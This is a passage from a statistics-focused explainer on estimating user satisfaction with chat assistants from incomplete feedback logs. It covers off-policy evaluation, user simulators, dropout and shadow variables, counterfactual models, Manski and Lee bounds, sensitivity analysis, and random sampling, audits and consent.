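*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier method, ENIGMA, that does not use the old assistant's probabilities. It treats the human as the environment in a reinforcement learning problem. For each combination of conversation history and reply, it estimates a single ratio, which is how often the combination would occur under the target policy divided by how often it occurs in the log. It then estimates the target policy's value as the average score in the log, weighted by these ratios.

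The underlying technique was designed for processes that never end, while conversations end after different numbers of turns. Jiang and colleagues therefore padded each conversation with dummy turns to a fixed length and joined its end to the start of another. They proved that this changes the average score only by a known factor. They also used RoBERTa, a language model trained on a large amount of text, so that the method could recognise similar sentences.

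In one test, 20 people each had five conversations with 24 flight-booking agents and scored them. ENIGMA estimated each agent's score using only the conversations with the other 23. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, compared with 0.73 for a method that simulated the customer. Among the better agents, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.37.

The second test used 29 agents that made small talk, and the average correlation was 0.97. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers removed conversations with agents similar to the one being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues explain that no off-policy method can work well when the log contains too little of what the target policy would do. A company replacing its model with a much better one is closer to the test with similar agents removed. It would also have few scores, whereas people had scored the conversations in these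 experiments.

### OTROPE: borrowing ratings from similar replies

Xiang and colleagues look for overlap in meaning instead of exact wording. Their method, OTROPE, needs human ratings of the old assistant's replies, unrated replies from the new one, and a language model that judges both. It averages the judge's scores for the new replies, then corrects the average using the judge's errors on the old ones.

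To choose the weights for these errors, OTROPE turns each request and reply into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses *optimal transport*, a method for moving one set of points onto another with the least total distance. In the simplest version, each new reply's weight goes to the nearest rated reply. Suppose three of four new replies are nearest to an old reply that the judge scored 0.2 too low, and the fourth is nearest to one that the judge scored 0.1 too high. The correction is then 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1, or +0.125. The full method spreads each weight over several nearby rated replies.

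This requires rated replies similar to every kind of reply the new assistant gives. It also requires the judge's errors to be similar for texts with similar embeddings, which could fail for two answers that differ only in one wrong number.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people preferred a model's replies to those of its opponents. These are the average errors in percentage points, using a weighted combination of small models as the judge:

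| Method | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Chatbot Arena) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Judge with an unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| A much larger judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

The advantage is clear on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies, but uncertain on RewardBench 2, where OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across ten runs.

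The test covers single replies, so it avoids both the added difficulty of longer conversations and the question of how users would respond. It also treats the human ratings as correct. With a chat log, OTROPE might correct for having few ratings on some topics, because requests on those topics have different embeddings. But it could not correct for dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied users when their requests and the replies are the same.

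### Simulating the rest of the conversation

An analyst can extend the direct estimator to whole conversations by training a model to play the user and letting the new assistant talk to it. Tennenholtz and colleagues show how a common way of training this simulator carries the old assistant's performance over into the estimate for the new one. Developers label each logged conversation after it ends, for example as a successful purchase, and train the simulator to write messages that fit the label.

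In the researchers' example, a shop can recommend an item that 80% of users buy or one that 20% buy. The old assistant recommended each half the time, so 50% of conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the better item would succeed 80% of the time. But the simulator still starts half of its conversations with the label "purchase" and generates user behavior to match, so the estimated success rate remains 50%.

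They recommend a simulator that predicts the user's state, such as mood and intention, from only the conversation so far, and suggest giving it the assistant's instructions. In a test with an extremely terse shopping assistant that was new to the simulators, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn, compared with 25.4 for a simulator with after-the-fact labels and 11.8 for the improved one. Negative sentiment appeared in 11.9% of cases with real users, 26.8% with the after-the-fact labels and 12.2% with the improved simulator.

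The improvement was less complete on WildChat. The task went unresolved in 85% of real conversations, 83% of those from a simulator with after-the-fact labels, and 77% of those from a simulator that predicted the user's state turn by turn. A simulator can write messages of the right length and still be wrong about how often users succeed, and the success rate matters more for estimating satisfaction.

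*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADWM, a model that simulates the websites and text games that AI agents work in. ADWM represents what the agent sees next as a list of numbers. It generates the list by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by the agent's last action and by how likely the new agent would be to take the actions that follow. The agent then acts on the result, and the process repeats. A separate part of the model predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

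The researchers compared ADWM with older estimators on six sets of agents, whose trajectory weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The average correlation with the true rankings was 0.82 for ADWM, −0.61 for importance weighting, and 0.48 for a version of it that divides by the sum of the weights.

Five of the six sets contained only five agents each, all versions of one agent that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. These agents differ far more than two candidate assistants usually would. One 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Even a correct ranking doesn't mean the estimated scores are accurate. ADWM also hasn't been tested on people, whose reactions are probably harder to predict than a shopping site's next page.

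### When leaving hides a reward

If the outcome is whether the user solved the problem before leaving, or how many satisfying replies they received, then leaving is part of the environment, like any other user response to a reply. The analyst needs no extra correction for it as long as the log records the outcome.

When a user leaves without revealing their opinion of a reply, the log is missing the reward for that reply. If the analyst infers satisfaction from follow-up messages, this happens with the last reply in every conversation.

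Wang, Xu and colleagues treat leaving as missing data in their study of off-policy evaluation, and their model fits this situation well. In this model, a person drops out right after an action, and neither the reward for that action nor the next state is recorded.

### Why the remaining users are sometimes enough

Their method estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after giving reply a in state s, where the state summarises the conversation so far. If R is the reward for that reply and S′ is the next state, then

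Q(s, a) = average of [R + γV(S′)] given s and a

V(S′) is the expected total reward from the next state onwards under the target policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. We define δ as R + γV(S′) − Q(s, a). When Q is correct, δ averages zero for every state and reply.

Now let η be 1 if the user stays and 0 if they leave. If rewards are missing at random, staying depends only on the conversation so far, and

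E[ηδ | s, a] = P(stay | s, a) × E[δ | s, a] = 0

The equation therefore still holds among the users who stay, and the analyst can fit Q to them without weights. Suppose 90% of users leave after a failed answer to a coding question, whatever they thought of it. The other 10% still show what usually happens after such an answer. The analyst then averages the estimated values over everyone who started a conversation, including those who left.

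A plain average of ratings of the sixth reply must be weighted to account for users who leave early. The unweighted method instead depends on the state recording everything relevant and on enough users remaining in every state.

If satisfaction with the latest reply affects who stays, δ no longer averages zero among the remaining users. In that case, Wang, Xu and colleagues weight each recorded turn by one over the probability that the user would stay, given the state, the reply, the reward and the next state. This probability is hard to estimate when the log lacks the rewards of everyone who left.

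### How a shadow variable identifies the weights

A variable that is related to staying only through satisfaction, called a shadow variable, can supply the missing information. Suppose an assistant writes code for 2,000 users, and the company later runs tests on the code that the users never see. Satisfied users stay 40% of the time, because many have what they need, while dissatisfied users stay 90% of the time.

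| | Users | Stay and are satisfied | Stay and are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes the hidden tests | 1,000 | 320 | 180 |
| Code fails the hidden tests | 1,000 | 160 | 540 |

Only 40% of the users who stay are satisfied (480 of 1,200). To correct this, the analyst looks for one weight for satisfied users, x, and one for dissatisfied users, y, that restore the original number in each row:

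320x + 180y = 1,000

160x + 540y = 1,000

The only solution is x = 2.5 and y = 1.11, the inverses of 40% and 90%. The weighted number of satisfied users is 480 × 2.5 = 1,200, or 60% of the total, which is correct.

An exact solution can still be wrong, as with response rates shared between topics. If dissatisfied users whose code failed stayed only 60% of the time, because they could see that the assistant couldn't solve the problem, the table would show 360 instead of 540 and the estimate would be 50%.

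Wang, Xu and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data in which people with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. These are the results for 1,000 people followed for up to ten steps, averaged over 250 simulated datasets:

| Why people drop out | Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | Remaining people, unweighted | −0.03 | 94% |
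| The unseen reward | Remaining people, unweighted | −0.61 | 82% |
| The unseen reward | Weighted, with the form of the dropout model known | −0.02 | 94% |
| The unseen reward | Weighted, with a more flexible dropout model | 0.00 | 93% |

An error of 0.61 is about as large as the random variation between datasets of this size. With 500 people, the unweighted error was almost the same, but the intervals were wider and 90% of them contained the true value. The weighted method had a valid shadow variable in the simulation, which a company might not have.

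The researchers also took complete records of 4,490 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hid parts of them so that more alert patients appeared to leave earlier. Without weights, the estimates for three new treatment policies were all about 0.7 too low, while the weighted estimates were within 0.1 of those from the complete records. All the methods ranked the three policies in the same order. A company that only needs to choose between assistants may therefore not need weights if missing data lowers every estimate equally, but it can't assume that it does when the assistants cause different people to leave.

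### Finding a shadow variable in chat

For the sepsis patients, the shadow variable was the previous measurement of how alert they were. The researchers argued that this helps predict current health but, once current health is known, doesn't help predict who leaves. The chat equivalent, satisfaction with the previous reply, is a poor choice because, of two users equally pleased with the latest answer, the one who found the previous three annoying is probably more likely to leave.

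Wang, Xu and colleagues also describe a study of children's mental health in which some teachers' assessments were missing. A parent's separate report could serve as the shadow variable, because it should agree with the teacher's view without affecting whether the teacher responds. Similarly, a company could pay someone to judge a sample of replies, including some that came just before a user left. The user never sees this judgement, so it can't cause them to leave. The same is true of a hidden test or a score from a language model.

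Even if the judgement is hidden, something else may affect both it and the decision to leave. For example, an annotator may prefer replies that end with a helpful question, and such replies also invite the user to continue. The dropout model should therefore include the closing question, the task and the length of the reply. The judgement must still help predict satisfaction among users with the same values of these features, which it could not do if it were based only on length.

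Hidden tests are probably the most convincing option for code, because they measure whether the answer works. They are less useful for creative writing, where a user may dislike a story that has no errors. When a shadow variable may not be valid, Wang, Xu and colleagues advise checking how the result changes with a different one.

### What would have happened in one conversation

A company can't tell from averages whether the new assistant would have satisfied a particular user who left. Suppose the old assistant satisfies 60% of users and the new one 80%. The new assistant might satisfy everyone the old one did, plus half of the others. Or it might satisfy everyone the old one disappointed, but only two-thirds of those the old one satisfied. A user disappointed by the old assistant has a 50% chance of being satisfied by the new one in the first case and a 100% chance in the second, but the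 averages are the same in both.

When there are only two possible outcomes, analysts often assume monotonicity, which here means that the new assistant would satisfy everyone the old one satisfied. This assumption leaves only the first case. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extends the idea to more than two outcomes.

The analyst supposes that each possible outcome j gets a score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, and that the outcome with the highest score occurs. pⱼ is the outcome's probability, and gⱼ is a random number drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Each outcome then occurs with probability pⱼ. To estimate what would have happened with another assistant, the analyst draws values of gⱼ consistent with what did happen, keeps them fixed, replaces the old probabilities with the other assistant's, and finds the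 highest score again.

Suppose that with the old assistant 50% of users solve their problem, 30% ask again and 20% leave without an answer. With the new one, the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. The Gumbel-max model then implies:

| With the old assistant, the user | Would solve the problem | Would ask again | Would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Asked again | 9% | 91% | 0% |
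| Left | 36% | 14% | 50% |

Nobody who asked again would have left with the other assistant, because leaving became less likely while asking again did not. This follows from a property Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*, which says that one outcome can change to another only if the second outcome's probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the first's.

This is a reasonable assumption, but no data can test it. If each user's outcome with the new assistant were drawn independently at random from the 60%, 30% and 10%, the averages would be the same, but 10% of those who solved their problem would have left with the new assistant. Even a randomised experiment could not distinguish between these models, because each user uses only one assistant.

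Oberst and Sontag use the model to find mistakes in an evaluation. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a good treatment policy, then hid the patients' blood sugar and whether they had diabetes. A new policy learned from the remaining data was worse than the original, but it looked better both with importance weighting and with a model of how patients' health changes.

For each patient, the researchers then used the model to simulate what would have happened under the new policy. In 10% of cases, the model predicted that a patient who died would probably have lived. The full record of one of these patients showed why the model was wrong. The new policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the model, which had no blood sugar data, predicted a quick recovery.

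A chat team could do the same with conversations where the user left but the model predicts that the new assistant would have kept them. If the predicted improvement depends on ignoring something the user clearly cared about, the team has reason to distrust the average too.

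## Bounding the answer and collecting data to test the assumptions

Every correction for missing feedback relies on an assumption about the users who gave none. The table lists the main methods, the assumption each one relies on, and the data that could show that assumption to be false.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | Can the log contradict this? | New data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
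| Average of the ratings | Satisfaction across all replies | Satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate | No, though uneven response between tasks is a warning | Ratings for a random sample of replies |
| Weighting and doubly robust estimation | Satisfaction across all replies | The log records everything that affects both rating and satisfaction, and every kind of reply can get a rating | Only the second part, if some kind of reply never gets one | The same random sample, compared within each task |
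| Heckman's correction | Satisfaction across all replies | The rating request affects who rates but not satisfaction, and unrecorded causes follow a normal distribution | Sometimes, through a partial test or an impossible estimate | A much more insistent request |
| Morandi and Viswanathan's informed model | Satisfaction across all replies | Prior beliefs about response rates are roughly right | Rarely, because many response rates fit the same counts | An audit that measures response rates |
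| ImplicitRM | Which replies users like | The model can separate liking a reply from being inclined to copy it | No, because swapping the two fits equally well | Ratings from users who didn't copy |
| Weighting with a shadow variable | Satisfaction of everyone, including people who left | The variable is related to leaving only through satisfaction | Sometimes, if no valid weights fit the data | A survey of people who left |
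| Off-policy weighting | Satisfaction with a new assistant | Users react the same way to the same conversation, and the old assistant could have given the new one's replies | Only the second part, if a few weights dominate | A small randomised trial of the new assistant |

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who accepts none of these assumptions can still report a range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines *partial identification* to mean that the data allow more than one value of a quantity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the simplest approach, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989. The analyst gives every missing outcome its lowest possible value, then its highest.

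In the earlier comparison of assistants A and B, each served 1,000 randomly assigned users, and only those who stayed answered the survey.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who stayed | 540 | 672 |
| Users who left | 280 | 80 |
| Satisfaction if nobody who left was satisfied | 54% | 67.2% |
| Satisfaction if everyone who left was satisfied | 82% | 75.2% |

The width of each range equals the share of users who left, 28 points for A and 8 for B. The ranges overlap, so the survey doesn't establish which assistant is better. B could be anywhere from 15 points behind A to 21 points ahead.

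Suppose the analyst assumes that people who left were no more satisfied than people who stayed. Then at most 75% of A's leavers and 73% of B's were satisfied, which narrows the ranges to 54–75% for A and 67.2–73% for B, though they still overlap. The assumption is reasonable if most people leave because they are disappointed, but wrong if many leave because they have their answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range, so readers can see how much the result depends on it.

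Worst-case bounds are nearly useless for ordinary ratings. In the log with 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 replies, satisfaction could be anywhere from 1.6% to 98%. The statistician William Cochran considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so wide.

### Lee's bounds for users who would stay with either assistant

The economist David Lee got narrower bounds by estimating the effect on a smaller group. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008), he studied Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme affected who had a job, and researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs. Worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages after four years ran from about −75% to +80%. Lee's method ruled out effects below −3.7% or above +11.2%, allowing for sampling error.

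For the two assistants, the method applies to people who would stay with whichever one they were assigned. It requires random assignment and *monotonicity*, which here means that everyone who would stay with A would also stay with B. In the earlier notation, S(B) ≥ S(A) for every user.

All 720 users who stayed with A then belong to this group. Because assignment was random, about 720 of the 920 who stayed with B belong to it too, and the other 200 would have left A. The analyst doesn't know which 200 they are, so he or she removes them in the two most extreme ways:

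| Which 200 of B's users to remove | Satisfaction among the other 720 | B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| 200 satisfied users | 472/720 = 65.6% | −9.4 points |
| 200 dissatisfied users | 672/720 = 93.3% | +18.3 points |

A's satisfaction rate is 75% in both rows. The effect therefore lies between about −9 and +18 points, so we still can't rank the two assistants. The width of this range depends mainly on the difference in retention, which is 20 points here. If the two assistants kept equal shares of users and monotonicity held, we wouldn't need to remove anyone, and comparing the users who stayed would give a single valid answer.

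Recording more about users can narrow the range. If the company knew who was patient, it could apply the method to each type separately. All the patient users stay, and their satisfaction rate is two points higher with B. The other 120 people in the group are impatient users who stayed with A and were all satisfied, so B can at best match A for them. This puts the overall effect between −9 and +2 points. In this example, B is clearly better for newcomers but may be worse for the people who would stay with either assistant.

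Monotonicity is a strong assumption. If B is better at coding but worse at fiction, some novelists might stay with A but leave B. Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable using only outcomes, treatment and selection. But a company that also records the task could reject it if novelists stayed with A more often than with B. Without monotonicity, as few as 640 people might be willing to stay whichever assistant they were given, and the range widens to between −23 and +28 points.

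Small violations of the assumptions behind Lee's bounds can matter. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the treatment has no effect on people who would stay in the sample either way, but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 and so exclude the true effect of zero.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, applied the method to two tasks and got a clear result for only one. Fewer people in the treatment group produced work, so the researchers trimmed the control group by 24% for one task and 29% for the other. The estimated effect on the first task was −5.0, with bounds of −7.0 and −3.3, so the finding of harm held. The estimate for the second task was +0.8, with bounds of −1.6 and +1.9, a range that includes zero. The paper also advises caution about assuming monotonicity for the second task.

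### How strong must an unseen factor be?

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a manager sees 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down and concludes that the assistant disappoints most users. The observed odds of approval are 16/20 = 0.8. If dissatisfied users are 1.25 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the true odds are 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and half of all users are satisfied. If the ratio is larger than 1.25, most users are satisfied and the manager's conclusion is wrong.

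An unseen factor could easily have this effect. Suppose half of the dissatisfied users and a fifth of the satisfied ones are in a bad mood, and a bad mood doubles the chance of rating. On average, dissatisfied users then rate 1.5 times as often as users in a good mood, and satisfied users 1.2 times as often, a ratio of 1.25. *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) provides similar calculations for medical studies, including one for the weakest selection that could explain away an apparent effect.

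The analyst can also set a limit on how much response probabilities vary. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that lets these unknown probabilities take any values between two limits. If no user is more than twice as likely to rate as any other, true satisfaction in the manager's log is between 29% and 62%. If some users may be up to five times as likely to rate as others, the range is 14% to 80%.

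Comparisons between assistants can be more reliable than estimates for one assistant. Suppose raw approval is 60% for one assistant and 70% for another, so the odds of approval are 1.5 and 2.33. If dissatisfaction increases the chance of rating by the same factor for both, the ranking is correct regardless of the factor's size. The ranking reverses only if the factor is at least 1.56 times as large for the assistant with 60% approval, which could happen if, for example, only that assistant invites complaints.

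For weighted estimates, Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, give a formula for the bias from leaving out a factor:

bias = ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R²/(1 − R²))

Y is the rating and w is its weight, scaled so that the weights average 1. The ideal weights are those the analyst would have used if the missing factor had been included. R² is the share of the variance of the ideal weights that comes from the error in the actual weights, and ρ is the correlation between that error and the ratings. The analyst can calculate the two variances from the log but has to consider a range of values for R² and ρ.

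In the earlier example with 60 coding and chat ratings, the weighted estimate of satisfaction was 75%. The ratings have a variance of 0.23, and the weights have a variance of 0.8. If the company would delay a launch at 70% satisfaction, the gap that matters is five points. An omitted factor could account for that gap if R² were 0.11 and ρ were 0.33.

To judge whether such a factor is plausible, Hartman and Huang suggest comparing it with recorded ones. For example, the analyst can leave the user's experience with the product out of the weights and see how large R² and ρ become. If they exceed 0.11 and 0.33, an unrecorded factor no stronger than experience could change the decision.

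Hartman and Huang use polls from October 2020 to show why this check is needed. In Michigan, weighting by age, gender, race, education, party and religion reduced Joe Biden's estimated lead from 7.3 to 4.6 points, but he won by 2.8. Weighting removed much of the bias, but the estimate was still nearly two points too high.

### A random sample of replies

The most useful new data is probably a rating for each of a few hundred randomly chosen replies. The company should choose the replies before it knows who will rate them, then use reminders, a short form or payment to get as many answers as possible. If it samples 400 replies, everyone answers and 80% are satisfied, the margin of error is about four points. The 36,000 voluntary ratings in the first section's example had a margin of error of half a point, but the estimate from them was off by 36 points.

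The company can also combine the sample with the existing log to estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. If 80% of users are satisfied and 1,000 replies receive 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, satisfied users rate 2% of the time (16 of 800) and dissatisfied users 10% (20 of 200). The company can apply these rates to later logs until it changes the buttons or users change their habits.

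Some people will ignore even a paid request. If 280 of the 400 users answer and 224 of them are satisfied, the worst-case range is 56% to 86%. The company can then pick some of the other 120 at random and try harder to reach them. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, show how to combine this second round with worst-case bounds. Because the people in the follow-up are a random sample of those who didn't answer, their answers can represent all 120, and only people who refuse twice need worst-case values.

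Coppock and colleagues tested the method in a survey experiment about political polarisation. Of 1,980 participants, 536 did not complete the second survey. The researchers picked 100 of them at random and raised the payment from $1 to $4, and 72 responded. On a scale from 0 to 6, the worst-case range for the effect narrowed from 3.25 points to 0.91.

The method assumes that people would give the same answer in either round, which Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*. A higher payment might make people more generous, and a phone call might make them more polite than an online form. Delay can also change their answers, because a programmer who was happy with a chatbot's reply on Monday may have found a bug in it by Friday. A company can test for these effects by randomly varying the payment, the format and the delay.

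### Asking the people who left

A small survey of people who left can settle a comparison that even a very large log cannot resolve. In the example, even if none of B's leavers were satisfied, A can match B only if at least 132 of A's 280 leavers (47%) were satisfied.

Suppose the company surveys 50 of A's leavers, chosen at random, and all 50 say they were dissatisfied. If 5.8% of A's leavers had been satisfied, a sample of 50 would include no satisfied leavers only 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of A's leavers were satisfied, and A's overall satisfaction is at most 54% + 0.28 × 5.8%, or about 56%. B's is at least 67.2%, so B is better, leaving aside sampling error in the other figures.

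The survey doesn't need answers from all 50 people. If only 36 answered, and all of them were dissatisfied, the company could count the other 14 as satisfied. Allowing for sampling error, A's overall satisfaction would then be at most about 65%, which is still below B's minimum.

The survey should ask people about the last reply they received and why they stopped. The second question separates people who got their answer from people who gave up. Some people will be impossible to reach, especially if the product doesn't require an account. The analyst should count them as missing instead of replacing them with people who are easier to contact.

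When a company surveys the same people every month, answering earlier surveys can change their later answers, an effect known as panel conditioning. Drawing a new random sample each month avoids this. Researchers often look for panel conditioning by comparing panel members with newly recruited people, but *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) warns that the two groups' answers can also differ because of who responds, since long-standing members are the ones who didn't drop out.

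### Randomising requests and replies

A company that randomises how prominent its rating request is, as in the two-group calculation for Heckman's correction, should show a very insistent version to a small share of users. It should also record every request it shows, including those users ignore. To check whether the request itself puts people off, it can compare how often each group returns.

Randomly varying the replies helps with off-policy evaluation. Suppose an assistant always answers factual questions briefly, and the company wants to know how users would react to detailed answers. The log lacks overlap because it contains no detailed answers to these questions, so no weighting can help. If the assistant instead gives a detailed answer 5% of the time and records that probability, 100,000 questions will yield about 5,000 detailed answers. Because the assistant chooses at random, experts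 are no more likely to receive one than beginners with the same question.

The company should usually randomise the answer style once per conversation. If the assistant chose separately for each of five replies, with a 5% chance of a detailed answer each time, only one conversation in 3.2 million would have five detailed answers. If it chose once at the start, 5% of conversations would be detailed throughout.

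Random variation gives some users a reply that the company expects to be worse. It therefore suits choices where the better option is uncertain, such as length or format, but not choices such as whether to give dangerous medical advice. The company also learns only how users react to the variations it tries.

### Expert audits

In an audit, experts judge a random sample of replies. This doesn't require any response from users, so it covers people who left or never rate, and experts can spot errors that users miss. An audit of 400 replies has about the same margin of error as 400 user ratings. The company can sample rare topics more heavily if it then weights each topic by its true share of replies.

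However, an expert's judgement can differ from the user's satisfaction. A doctor may approve of an answer that a patient couldn't understand, or reject one that the patient loved. The company should therefore also have experts judge some replies from the random user sample, and measure how often experts and users agree. Using replies that users chose to rate would bring back the selection problem, because experts may agree more with people who have strong opinions.

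An audit could also test the methods themselves. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend calibrating their system's alert thresholds once on labelled data, but leave confirming their method on a labelled production system to future work. They also acknowledge that language models judging replies tend to favour long answers and their own writing. A company that uses a language model as an auditor should check a sample of its judgements against human judgements.

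### Did each group lose the same people?

A common check on a randomised comparison is to test whether the same share of people left each group. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports this check for an experiment in which a chatbot tried to persuade British adults to support a policy. Participants saw no disclosure, a label saying the chatbot was an AI, or that label plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions. Disclosing the aim and instructions cut the average change in attitude from about 13 points to 6 on a 100-point scale.

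The percentages and final group sizes they report imply these counts:

| Group | Reached the policy page | Did not finish | Share | Expected if rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 543 | 34 | 6.3% | 40.8 |
| AI label | 538 | 44 | 8.2% | 40.5 |
| AI label and aim | 541 | 44 | 8.1% | 40.7 |

A chi-squared test compares the observed and expected counts of people who dropped out and people who finished in each group. The analyst squares each difference, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results, which total 1.86. If the true dropout rates were equal, chance would produce a total at least this large 39% of the time, so the difference in dropout rates isn't statistically significant.

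This doesn't prove that the groups stayed balanced. The gap in dropout between the AI label and no disclosure is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 5.0, so the label might have driven away as many as one person in 20. Of the 122 people who dropped out, 67 left before the groups saw anything different, which makes an effect of the disclosures harder to detect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr repeated the test with only the people who reached the instructions page and again found no significant difference (p = 0.51).

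Even a modest dropout rate leaves an effect uncertain if the analyst makes no assumptions about the people who dropped out. Final attitudes averaged about 7 points lower with the aim disclosed than with the label alone, but worst-case bounds on that effect run from about −15 to +2. The result is still convincing, because reversing it would require nearly everyone who dropped out of one group to hold one extreme view and nearly everyone who dropped out of the other to hold the opposite view.

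Different kinds of people can also drop out of each group even when the dropout rates are equal. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) gives the example of a remedial maths programme in state schools. Some weak students drop out of schools without the programme, while in schools with it, some parents move strong students to private schools because classes have grown. The same number may leave each kind of school, but schools with the programme keep more weak students and fewer strong ones.

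Ghanem and colleagues recommend comparing the treatment and control groups on outcomes measured before the experiment, both among people who stayed and among people who left. They apply this to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to send their children to school. Among children who remained in the data, 87% to 88% of each group had been enrolled at the start, compared with about 61% of each group among children who dropped out of the data. Comparing the two groups therefore looks fair for the children who remained, but the result may not apply to the others.

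A chat company could compare how often users complained or returned before it assigned them to an assistant. New users have no such history, so it would have to rely on weaker information, such as their device and first request. The company should also limit the number of comparisons. Ghanem and colleagues found that experimenters who made this kind of check typically used about 17 variables without correcting for the number of tests. With that many variables, at least one will often differ by chance.

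When dropout clearly differs between groups, its pattern can help explain the bias. *Good Question!* (2026) tested whether positive feedback encourages people to contribute to a question-and-answer site. The study lost 32.8% of the control group and 28.5% of the group that received the most feedback, mainly because users deleted their questions. Users were more likely to delete unanswered questions, so 20.7% of the remaining control questions had an answer from the start, compared with 13.8% in the high-feedback group. The paper's conclusions still held under Lee's bounds.

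### Consent, privacy and the burden on users

Many of these studies must ask for consent, which creates another filter. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 88 of the 228 people who left a partial record had submitted only the consent page. People who refuse to have their chats studied may differ from those who agree, for example because they discuss their health. A company should report how many people refused and count them as missing. If 30% refuse, the worst-case range is at least 30 percentage points wide.

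Some experiments are hard to explain in advance without changing how people behave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr obtained approval from a university ethics board, asked participants for consent and told them afterwards that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. A company poses less risk by secretly testing reply lengths than by secretly testing persuasion or flattery, but users may reasonably object to either.

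Audits also raise a privacy concern, because strangers read the conversations. Removing names and addresses helps, but a detailed account of an illness or a dispute at work may still identify someone. The company can reduce the risk by auditing fewer conversations, restricting who sees them and deleting the copies afterwards. It could also ask users to rate their own conversations and collect only the ratings.

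Contacting former users can be intrusive, since some of them left to get away from the product. Sending one message with an easy way to decline is easier to justify than sending repeated reminders, even though reminders would raise the response rate.

Frequent requests also irritate people who stay, and may drive away the impatient users whose opinions are already missing. Random sampling keeps this burden small. For a product with a million users, getting 500 answers at an expected response rate of 70% means asking only one user in about 1,400.
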